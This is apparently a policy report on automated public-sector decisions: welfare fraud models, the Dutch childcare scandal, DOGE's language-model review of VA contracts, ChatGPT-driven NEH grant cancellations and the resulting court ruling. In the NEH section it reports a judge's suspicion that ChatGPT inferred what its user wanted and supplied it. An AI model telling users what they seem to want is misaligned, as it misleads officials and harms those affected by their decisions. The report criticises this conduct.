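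What a model is set to look for can also determine who gets investigated. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the agency did not record race. Selecting returns by the total tax underreported would not have produced higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Trying to minimise the number of audits that found nothing, or concentrating on wrongly claimed tax credits, tended to raise those rates. An agency that judges its model only by the share of checks that find an error could create a similar disparity.

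Records also don't show errors involving people nobody has checked. If officials have mostly investigated self-employed claimants, most known errors will involve those claimants, and a model trained on those errors will direct officials to investigate more of them. DWP sensibly guards against this in its advances model by also sending officials a random sample of requests that the model rates as low-risk, without telling them which requests the model flagged.

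### Consistently wrong

Suppose a man needs 20 hours of care a month, and five assessors would award him 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 hours. On average they miss by 2.4 hours. A program that awards everyone like him 17 hours is consistent, but it misses by 3 hours and gives them all less than they need. A program that always awards 19 hours misses by only 1, so it would be better than the assessors. Consistency is therefore worth having only if the error the program repeats is smaller than the variation it removes. Robodebt, for example, consistently applied a wrong method.

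A second assessor might also correct the first one's mistake, but the program will give the man 17 hours every time he asks. The same reservation applies to GPT-5's perfect score. A judge who departs from a rule may be careless, or may have noticed that the rule produces an absurd result, and a score for following the law counts both as errors.

Automated decisions are easier to correct than human ones, which is a better argument for automation than consistency is. Changing one number in a program is much easier than changing the habits of a thousand assessors. But someone first has to find out that the number is wrong, and consistent results don't reveal that.

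### Why most flagged people may be innocent

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 claims, 4% of which are wrong. Its model flags 75% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Number of claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 300 |
| Correct | 9,600 | 960 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,260 |

Of the 1,260 people flagged, 960 (76%) did nothing wrong. The model classified 89% of all claims correctly, less than the 96% that a program flagging nobody would achieve. It is still useful, because about one in four flagged claims contains an error, compared with one in 25 claims chosen at random. The same results would support an agency's claim that the model is six times better than chance and a campaign group's objection that it is wrong about three in four of the people it flags.

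The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common errors are. If 24% of the claims were wrong, the same model would flag 1,800 wrong claims and 760 correct ones, so 70% of its flags would be right.

The false flags may also fall unevenly. Suppose that migrants made 2,000 of the claims and other people made 8,000, and that 4% were wrong in each group. The 960 false flags could then divide like this:

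| | Migrants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 1,920 | 7,680 |
| False flags | 480 | 480 |
| Chance that a correct claim is flagged | 25% | 6.25% |
| Wrong claims caught | 60 of 80 | 240 of 320 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 33% |

The totals haven't changed, but an honest migrant is now four times as likely as anyone else to face a check.

Even if flags were equally reliable for both groups, migrants with correct claims could be checked more often than other people with correct claims. Suppose instead that 8% of migrants' claims were wrong and 3% of other people's, perhaps because the form was available in only one language. There would still be 400 wrong claims, and the model could still catch 75% of them in each group. For 24% of flags to be right in each group, it would have to flag 384 of the 1,840 correct claims from migrants (21%) and 576 of the 7,760 from others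 (7%). Migrants with correct claims would then be nearly three times as likely to be checked.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved in 2016 that this conflict is general. When the true rate of errors differs between groups, an imperfect model can't give both groups equally reliable flags, equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of missed errors all at once. More data may reduce the conflict by making the model more accurate, but as long as it makes mistakes, somebody has to decide which inequality to accept.

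### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Entitlement depended partly on lawful residence, which the tax authority could have checked without treating foreign citizenship as a sign of risk.

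Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in a 2026 commentary, describe dual nationality as a risk factor built into the model. According to the regulator, however, the model's indicator showed only whether someone was a Dutch citizen, while the tax authority separately kept old records of people's second nationalities and its officials used nationality when searching for organised fraud. Some of the discrimination therefore came from officials' searches, which did not use the model's scores.

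Officials also decided what happened after a check. They stopped payments and demanded proof. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, they reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and owed the nursery €200 could have to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. In some investigations, officials treated every family that used a suspected childcare agency as a suspect. They also refused payment plans to parents they judged, often on little evidence, to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

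Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that roughly 35,000 families were wrongly accused and that some lost their homes. They attribute the accusations to the self-learning system, which overstates its role. Without the nationality indicator, the model would have sent officials to different parents, who would have faced the same all-or-nothing demands. But the model made the harm more unequal, and because officials received a score without an explanation, they had little chance of seeing why certain families kept appearing. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

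### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it built Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025. The city left out nationality, gender and age. It used 15 other characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and chose a type of model that people could inspect. It also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project.

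Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias, since other characteristics can carry much of the same information. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality or a migrant background more often than others. The gap shrank after the developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. But when the city tried Smart Check on real applications for three months in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also did not reduce the number of investigations or choose cases better than caseworkers did, and the city dropped it that November.

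Critics of welfare algorithms can reasonably say that Amsterdam, a rich and careful city with good intentions, could not make one fair. The failure seems to support only a narrower conclusion, because one model trained on a few thousand past investigations doesn't settle what larger ones can do. The comparison with caseworkers was the most useful part of the exercise, since it gave the city a reason to stop that didn't depend on how anyone defined fairness. After the city abandoned Smart Check, the selection remained with caseworkers, and agencies seldom examine their own staff for bias as closely as Amsterdam examined its model.

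### The Universal Credit model

In November 2026 DWP confirmed that it was testing machine learning for a similar job on a far larger scale, selecting existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews look for incorrect payments. The claimant has two weeks to send the evidence an agent requests, and DWP may suspend payments if they miss the deadline. The claimant then answers questions by phone. So far, DWP has selected most of the claims using simple rules and some at random, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

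The department overpaid an estimated £6.7 billion of Universal Credit in 2025-26, or 8.5% of spending, down from 9.7% a year earlier. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, it defends the trial on the grounds that the model only helps to choose cases and a member of staff makes every decision about them. DWP says case reviews have saved £1.7 billion. Sarah Healey, its most senior official, said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly. Some of the selection criteria would stay secret to prevent fraud.

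A few weeks earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group. The reply is consistent with the trial, because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation. But an agent who suspects fraud during a review passes the claim to the counter-fraud team, so the reply does not rule out indirect referrals.

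Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab object that only 21% of reviews find payment errors, so about four claimants in five go through the process for nothing. The auditor reports a similar rate for 2024-25, when the department completed 924,000 reviews and found something wrong in 20%. The other 740,000 or so claimants had been paid correctly. The burden on them is harder to measure. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review, and their accounts raised significant questions about whether the process was fair.

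A low success rate is partly a reason to develop a better model. DWP found errors in 24% of the claims it sampled at random for its annual statistics, so the existing rules appear to do worse than random selection. The department replies that it counts any error above 10p in the random sample but looks for larger errors in the reviews. This explanation is reasonable, but it does not show how well the rules work. The trial could show this if DWP applied one threshold to claims chosen by the model, by the rules and at random, and published all three success rates.

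DWP's record with the advances model gives some reason for concern about bias. For 2024-25, the department compared groups on how often the model flagged their requests and how often officials then refused the flagged requests. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flag confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
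| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a fault, since the model flagged them nearly three times as often and was right much less often. Non-UK nationals resemble the migrants in the second example above. A flag was about as reliable for them as for UK nationals, but many more of them had to prove that an honest request was genuine. Nationality was apparently not an input. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, was satisfied from confidential information that nationality was not a risk factor in the model.

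DWP treats a result as good if the rate at which the model flags a group and the rate at which officials confirm those flags move in the same direction. A plainly poor result can pass this test. The result for couples passes because both rates were lower than for single people, but the model flagged couples almost as often and was right only a quarter as often. The result for people with an illness also passes. The Administrative Fairness Lab has said that earlier DWP tools flagged disabled claimants disproportionately, but in these data the model flagged people who reported an illness much less often than others.

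Other evidence of bias is less detailed. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In its accounts for that year, DWP said the analysis raised no immediate concerns. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* also reports disparities in several of DWP's pilot models. In the 2025 assessment, DWP could test for only one of nine legally protected characteristics, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. The assessment therefore cannot show whether the model treats ethnic groups equally.

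In the department's favour, an honest claimant whom the model flagged typically waited only one extra day for an advance. The model was 2.9 times better than random selection at finding requests that officials then refused. But the gains were small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model led to about 7,000 refusals and saved less than £5 million in three years, and that the cost of building and running it is unknown. DWP promised to retrain the model and sent MPs a further assessment of its effectiveness in July (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). A biased case-review model could do more harm, because people have to do more for a review and their regular income is at risk.

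### Ranking people for scarce help

Even perfectly accurate predictions don't determine who should come first when there isn't enough help for everyone. Suppose a city has one flat and two applicants. The flat would cut Ana's risk of being homeless next year only from 90% to 80%, because she also needs treatment that the city doesn't offer. It would cut Ben's risk from 50% to 10%. Ana comes first if the city ranks applicants by risk, but Ben does if it ranks them by benefit. The predictions are the same either way, so the city has to decide whether it owes more to the person in greatest danger or the person it can help most.

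An agency must also choose how to use a ranking. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two simple methods. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed portion of the places, so no category is left with nothing. The researchers applied both methods to shelter data from a large North American city, with families taking priority over single adults. Neither method gave refugees priority as such, but refugees benefited under both because more of them were in families.

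If the city could house 5% of the people in its shelters, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else. Refugees would have a 26% better chance of getting a home, which someone waiting for one might notice, although an official might think the gap of about one percentage point trivial. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% would halve refugees' advantage to 13%, but some families who would have got a home under strict ranking would lose it to single adults.

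When help is scarce, small changes in the share of people who receive it can greatly change the relative difference between groups. If 40% of one group and 1% of another receive help, the first group's chance is 40 times as high. Raising both shares by one percentage point leaves the gap at 39 points but cuts the ratio to about 20. Moon and Guha therefore warn against treating better targeting as a substitute for a bigger budget, since strict ranking can produce its starkest disparities when there is least to distribute.

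The model is deliberately simple. It assumes, for example, that everyone within a category has the same chance, which is seldom true of real waiting lists. Some disparities are also fair, because a city may have good reason to house children first. But people chose the order of the categories and the 70:30 split, and a more accurate model would give the city no reason to prefer 70:30 to 60:40. A lottery would avoid ranking and treat applicants equally in one sense, but it would sometimes pass over a family in danger for someone who could safely wait.

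## Automated decisions about grants, contracts and public institutions

When software wrongly marks an organisation as a poor use of money, everyone who depends on that organisation bears the loss, whereas a wrongly refused benefit claim usually affects one household. If the invented council stopped booking places at the northern care home and the home closed, all 40 residents would have to move, including the 18 who pay their own fees.

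Decisions about contracts and institutions also rely on different evidence from decisions about individual claimants. A program can check a claimant's age against one field in a database. To judge whether a hospital still needs a maintenance contract, it may have to read 80 pages and know what happens on the ward when the equipment breaks. It has to judge a school by its performance record, and a bad year may mean poor teaching or just an unusual group of pupils.

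The organisation may also depend on the body making the decision for its income. A care home that gets half its fees from the council will hesitate to challenge the council's calculations, because the same officials will decide on next year's placements. A university or a large supplier has lawyers and accountants to help it contest a decision, but few benefit claimants do, and a village charity probably has neither.

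### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it hires private companies for much of the work that supports them. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA had about 76,000, so spending an hour on each would have taken about 475 people a month of full-time work. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, recruited Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, to speed up the review. According to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom that obtained his code, he started on 17 March and finished a first version of his tool on his second day, using AI to help write it.

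The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI language model twice, each time giving it only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted facts such as the contract number and total value. It then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. The main instruction was to spare anything that directly supported patient care.

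The most conspicuous error came in the first pass, when the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Adding up those values to estimate possible savings would have given about $37 billion. Sometimes the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page, and sometimes it had received an outdated version of the contract. It didn't need to look for the values, because public databases such as USASpending already held them.

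ProPublica also published the instructions for the second pass, with comments from experts in AI and procurement. The instructions used terms such as "core medical/benefits" without defining them. The model had to judge whether prices were reasonable with nothing to compare them with. The instructions also listed jobs that VA staff could supposedly take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason, while the department had a hiring freeze and aimed to cut about 80,000 jobs. The model also flagged internet connections for VA offices because they were "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care".

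One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, the hoists that staff use to reposition patients, and described them as critical safety devices. Although the model entered "not found" in every field, it treated the contract as one for administrative support and flagged it.

DOGE staff revised the instructions as they went along. ProPublica found that every clarification about past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than ones it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought one set of changes probably followed a colleague's complaint that the tool wasn't aggressive enough.

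Correcting only one kind of error can make a tool worse while it seems to improve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contracts are wasteful, and the first version of a tool flags 60 of them along with 90 useful ones. After complaints that it misses too much waste, a second version flags 80 wasteful contracts and 270 useful ones. Someone who checks only for missed waste will see an improvement, but the share of flagged contracts that are wasteful has fallen from 40% to 23%.

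### What a better model would have fixed

Lavingia blamed some of the faults on the older model he had to use because the VA already had it under contract. This seems partly fair. A current model could read each contract to the end and would less often mistake another number for the price. It would probably have found the sentence about critical safety devices, and it might have declined to judge a contract it had no information about.

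A more capable model would not have fixed the other faults. Even if it read an outdated contract perfectly, it would report an outdated price. A contract does not show whether the VA has electricians to spare or which services federal law requires it to provide, so someone would still have to supply that information. Nothing in the process stopped a contract with no extracted facts from reaching the list of candidates for cancellation. A more capable model would also have followed one-sided instructions more closely.

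Lavingia's main defence was that the tool only produced a list. He said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output, that VA staff corrected the wrong values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA also described several rounds of review by its own experts.

The vetting may well have caught most of the mistakes. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica could identify only about two dozen of them that the VA had cancelled. There may be more, because the department did not give details even to members of Congress who asked. One of the cancelled contracts was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, so it might have cancelled some of the two dozen even without the tool.

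But employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to defend a contract on an earlier list had to explain why it was essential in one sentence of no more than 255 characters, according to an internal email.

### More than 1,400 humanities grants

Two other DOGE employees used AI on grants, and in their case the cancellations took effect. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and teaching. Expert panels normally assess the applications, a council of private citizens advises on them, and the agency's chair decides. Over about three days in April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients learned that they had lost their grants, which were worth over $100 million in total. McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the recipients' challenge,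 gives the fullest account in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

The cuts began with presidential orders to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated how strongly each one promoted these things, marking many "not applicable". Then the two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over. Neither had worked in government or the humanities before.

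Fox used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 short descriptions from a spreadsheet, according to the *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. For each he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

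Asked whether a project related to inclusion "at all", ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of the oldest house in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It also answered yes for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome and a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project for veterans in West Texas. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what its user wanted and supplied it. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any museum or archive that hopes to attract visitors relates to inclusion in some way. Fox could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by giving 50 applications to someone who knew the field and comparing that person's answers with ChatGPT's.

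Combining ChatGPT's "yes" answers with the staff's own ratings gave 1,057 grants labelled as DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh then cancelled about 400 others, mainly because the Biden administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants survived, including one for the papers of George Washington. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore saved very few grants. A more accurate model would have changed the reason recorded for many cancellations, but probably not whether the grants were cancelled.

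On 1 April the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects with no DEI component, but he added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox sent the notices himself, from an address outside the agency's usual system, with McDonald's typed signature. McDonald later testified that he had made the final decision, but McMahon did not believe him. McDonald hadn't known that the written reasons came from ChatGPT.

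Working this way saved only about a week, although speed was the justification for it. At an hour per application, nine people could have reread all 1,400 in a month, while Fox and Cavanaugh took three weeks.

### What the court decided, and how much of it concerned AI

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. Two of her grounds did not involve AI, and AI played only a partial role in the others.

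| Ground | What the officials did wrong | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | DOGE employees made decisions that Congress had entrusted to the agency's chair | Nothing |
| Political association | They targeted grants because the Biden administration had awarded them | Nothing |
| Viewpoint discrimination | They cancelled grants that seemed to express support for DEI | It applied their test to grants that staff had not flagged |
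| Equal protection | They selected grants by race, religion, sex and similar traits | It wrote reasons that referred to these traits |

The government argued that ChatGPT had made any judgement about viewpoints. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and copied the answers into its lists. Nobody could identify a case where Fox had disagreed with an answer and spared the grant. An agency that adopts a program's classification is therefore as responsible for it as if an official had written it.

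The government's stronger argument was that it need not pay for every kind of speech. The Supreme Court has let Congress refuse to subsidise lobbying or to fund family-planning projects that promote abortion. McMahon answered that Congress had set the limits in those cases. In this case, Congress had told the agency to support work on minority and tribal cultures, and DOGE had treated those subjects as grounds for cancelling grants. She accepted that a new administration may choose different priorities for future grants, within the law.

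McMahon's finding on viewpoint may be the easiest to contest. Fox asked about a subject, so a book attacking DEI would presumably have got a yes as well. When governments hand out money, they have more freedom to choose between subjects than between opinions. But DOGE announced that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", which sounds like a preference between opinions. McMahon also held that it didn't matter whether a project really promoted DEI, since the officials had cancelled it believing that it did.

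On equal protection, the government said it had not classified grants by race or sex and was pursuing merit and savings. But Fox testified that a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in 1873, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". Nobody had compared the merit of any grants. Fox had also searched descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay" before he used ChatGPT, so there was evidence of this kind of selection even without the AI.

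Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's note for grant recipients, suggests that the ruling could provide a framework for challenging other cuts made with similar technology. The ruling would help most where the criterion for the cuts was unlawful. The plaintiffs also argued that the cuts were arbitrary, the usual ground for challenging a careless decision in American law. McMahon did not decide that claim because of doubts about which court could hear it. If an agency used ChatGPT to find projects that were behind schedule and it misread half the progress reports, those errors alone would not fall under any of the four grounds in the table.

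McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again for the same reasons. She did not order it to pay the money immediately, and the agency can still end a grant on lawful grounds specific to that grant. By 30 June the agency was offering to reinstate grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). The government appealed on 6 July, but ACLS (2026) told its members that the ruling remained binding during the appeal and that they should file their paperwork by 13 July. The plaintiffs are also appealing over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, which they lost earlier in the case.

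### The Wellington staffing report

A report can threaten a public institution even when no program chooses what to cut. In November 2025 Wellington City Council in New Zealand released *Future Fit Pōneke*, a NZ$435,000 report by Deloitte that initially claimed the council had 330 surplus staff. In September 2026 the mayor, Andrew Little, alleged that AI had written "large chunks" of it, according to Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*. Cross's article is a secondary account on a trade news site and misdates Deloitte's Australian report, so its details need some caution.

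Deloitte's report allegedly overstated staff costs by at least NZ$21.5 million. Deloitte allegedly included vacant posts in the headcount, costed part-time staff at full-time salaries and treated any job with "project" in its title as a duplicate. Some of its employment data was reportedly three years old and came from the Taxpayers' Union, a pressure group, although the council had current figures.

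Errors like these compound. For example, a team might have ten posts, each with a full-time salary of $100,000, but only seven staff, who all work four days a week. The team costs $560,000 a year. Counting all ten posts at full salary gives $1 million, so closing the team seems to save almost twice as much as it would. The council's finance office could have caught the errors by comparing the report's total with the payroll.

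Deloitte said that it uses "a range of tools and technologies", including AI, but had not publicly addressed the specific errors when Cross wrote. Cross reports no refund, unlike in Australia, where the firm repaid part of its fee over invented references. It is unknown whether AI caused the mistakes in Wellington, and a consultant could have made all of them without it.

The Public Service Association, the union for council staff, pointed out that the report carried a disclaimer that readers should validate its assumptions and not rely on it for decisions. The disclaimer may protect the consultant, but it does little for employees whose jobs are among the 330. The union also objected that the report gave no evidence for its assumption that AI could raise productivity by up to 50%. If the council cut posts on that basis and the gains didn't come, residents who need in-person help would be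 among the first affected.

### Choosing which schools and hospitals to inspect

Inspectorates can't visit every institution often, so many use data to decide where to go first. Using a model this way is much safer than using one to cancel contracts, because a school flagged by mistake gets an unnecessary inspection, which is stressful but lets the staff show what they do. The greater danger is that the model fails to flag a bad school or hospital.

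The Care Quality Commission once used a system called Intelligent Monitoring to assess NHS trusts, the bodies that run groups of hospitals. It combined many indicators of hospital performance and placed each trust in one of six risk bands. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2017) compared the system's results for 103 trusts with the grades inspectors later gave them. When the top three bands were treated as high risk, the system classified only 48% of trusts correctly and put 43 poorly performing trusts in the lower bands.

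It did slightly better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 13 trusts inadequate, and 6 of those had been in the highest band. The figures imply that another 21 trusts in that band were not inadequate. About 22% of the trusts in the highest band were therefore inadequate, compared with 13% of all trusts, but with so few trusts, chance could explain the gap. The study reports 73% accuracy for this test, but a system that predicted no trust would be inadequate would have been 87% accurate.

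Results for schools have been more encouraging. In 2017 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British policy consultancy, built a model to predict which schools would do badly at their next inspection by Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate. About 65% of the schools that inspectors rated below "good" were among the 10% with the highest predicted risk. A random 10% of schools would have included about 10% of them. Ofsted adopted machine learning for its own risk assessments in 2018, using data such as exam results, staffing and parents' survey answers. Experienced inspectors looked at further information before Ofsted chose schools to inspect.

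These scores treat the inspectors' grades as correct. If inspectors give exam results too much weight, the model will learn to do the same and still seem accurate. The inspectors and the model could then both miss a bullying problem at a school with good results.

From 2012 to 2020, England exempted schools with the top grade, "outstanding", from routine inspection, and Ofsted returned only if its risk assessment or something else raised a concern. After routine visits resumed, Ofsted fully inspected 370 of these schools in 2021–22. Only 17% kept the top grade, and 21% fell below "good". These figures overstate the decline among exempt schools generally, because Ofsted started with the schools it hadn't visited for longest and had changed its inspection criteria in the meantime. They still suggest that monitoring from a distance missed many problems.

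DWP checks its advances model with a random sample, and an inspectorate can do the same. Suppose it makes 500 visits a year and picks 50 of them at random from schools that the model rates as safe. Five failures among the 50 would suggest that about one in ten of the "safe" schools is failing. Such a small sample gives only a rough estimate, but without it the inspectorate would have no estimate of the failure rate among these schools.

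### The gap in the law

Most of the rules that protect people from automated decisions don't cover institutions. Article 22 and Australia's disclosure rule protect only individuals, so a museum or a care company can't rely on either, even if a program decided its case entirely. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an American professor who lost a $60,000 NEH grant for a book about a temple theft, might have had an argument under Article 22 if the agency had been European, but a university that lost a grant for its archive would not. Canada's directive is an exception because it also covers businesses.

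Public law is the main alternative. In England a court can overturn a funding cut if the authority followed an unfair procedure or ignored something relevant. In *Capenhurst v Leicester City Council* (2004), voluntary groups successfully challenged the loss of their council grants because the council had not told them during consultation what criteria it would use. The same reasoning should apply if the criteria are in a program, because a charity can't respond to an 80% occupancy threshold it doesn't know about.

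Contracts give limited protection. American government contracts usually let the agency end them for its own convenience. The supplier can then claim for work already done and some of its costs, but not for the profit it would have made on the rest. If the VA ended the ceiling-lift contract this way, the supplier might have no legal claim about the software's mistake. The patients who rely on the lifts aren't parties to the contract.

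Under US regulations, an agency can end a grant if the recipient breaks its terms or, where the law allows, if the project no longer serves the agency's priorities. The regulations also let recipients object to some terminations. The NEH notices said "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification impossible. The version McMahon quotes accused recipients of breaking their grant agreements, although nobody had checked whether they had. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

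American grant recipients also have to work out which court can hear their claim. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually can't set aside an unlawful decision. The government argued that the NEH case belonged there. McMahon disagreed because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power, and that court can't hear free speech claims. But two emergency orders by the Supreme Court in 2025 suggest that ordinary complaints about a badly reasoned grant termination may have to go there. A recipient whose only complaint is that the software misread its application could therefore be in a weaker position than one that lost its grant because officials disliked its politics.

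Going to court also takes time and nerve. The ruling came 13 months after the cancellations, and a charity with three months of reserves could have closed long before then. But an interim order in 2025 stopped the agency from committing the money to other projects. Large associations also sued on behalf of their members, and McMahon let individual recipients represent the whole group, so a small museum didn't have to confront its funder alone.

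### What an affected body needs before the decision

Most of these mistakes would have been easy to correct beforehand if the organisation concerned had known about them. It therefore needs notice of the proposed decision and the real reason for it. The invented council could write to the northern home on 1 March to say that it proposes to book six fewer beds from April because occupancy has stayed below 80% for four months. The home can dispute that reason, but it would have little to respond to if the letter said that it no longer fits the council's priorities.

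The home also needs to see the data about itself and what the software produced from them. A supplier could quickly have told the VA that its contract was worth $35,000, not $34 million. Lavingia published his code, and some contractors wrote to him to find out how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. Publishing the code was useful, but the code contained only the general instructions. A supplier would also have needed the values and reasons that the model had produced for its own contract.

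Having enough time to reply matters as much as having the right to reply. Four weeks would let the care home's manager collect invoices from the decorators whose work had closed ten rooms. Residents' families should also hear about the proposal. In 2018 the Court of Appeal found Ofsted's procedure fair to a failing school partly because the school could comment on a draft report before publication. Inspectorates and councils could let institutions comment on a model's output in the same way.

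Finally, the reply has to reach someone who knows the service and can change the outcome. At the NEH, McDonald could see that several of ChatGPT's reasons made no sense, but he couldn't save the grants. Fox had that power but knew almost nothing about the humanities. For the care home, that person might be a contract manager who has visited it and can restore the bookings without asking the finance department.

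Waiting four weeks for a reply costs the council £24,000 if it pays £1,000 a week for each of the six empty beds. This is a modest price for avoiding the mistaken closure of a home with 40 residents, though a council with hundreds of contracts might reserve the full procedure for larger cuts. If the council has evidence that residents are in danger, it should protect them at once and then hear from the owner within days, but four months of low occupancy is not that kind of emergency.

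## Review by a human official

Public bodies often answer criticism of an automated system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. DWP says this about its Universal Credit trial, and Sahil Lavingia said it about his list of hospital contracts. How reassuring this is depends on what the person actually does.

Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome before it takes effect. Suppose software at a benefits agency recommends refusing some claims. Officials could respond in four ways, and only the last would count as meaningful involvement.

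| What the official does | In every case? | Before the refusal takes effect? | Could it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the refusal without opening the file | Yes | Yes | Only in theory |
| Spot-checks 5% of refusals | No | Sometimes | Only in the sample |
| Reviews a refusal if the claimant appeals | No | No | Yes, but late |
| Reads the file, then decides whether to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

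A spot check can show how often the software is wrong, but it doesn't help claimants outside the sample. A review on appeal may be thorough, but it comes after the claimant has gone without the money, and only if she knows she can ask for it.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

In Britain, these differences determine which data protection rules apply. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

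Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The rules apply if the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Article 22D lets ministers add detail through regulations, including on what counts as meaningful involvement.

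A council could therefore let software refuse parking permits without a law that authorises automated refusals. It would still need the ordinary legal power to issue permits, and it would have to provide the safeguards. An agency would have less freedom to automate decisions on a disability benefit that depends on health records, because it would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that covers the decision.

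The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should look at the case while they can still affect the outcome, and should have the authority and discretion to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the recommendation. This applies to every case, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement.

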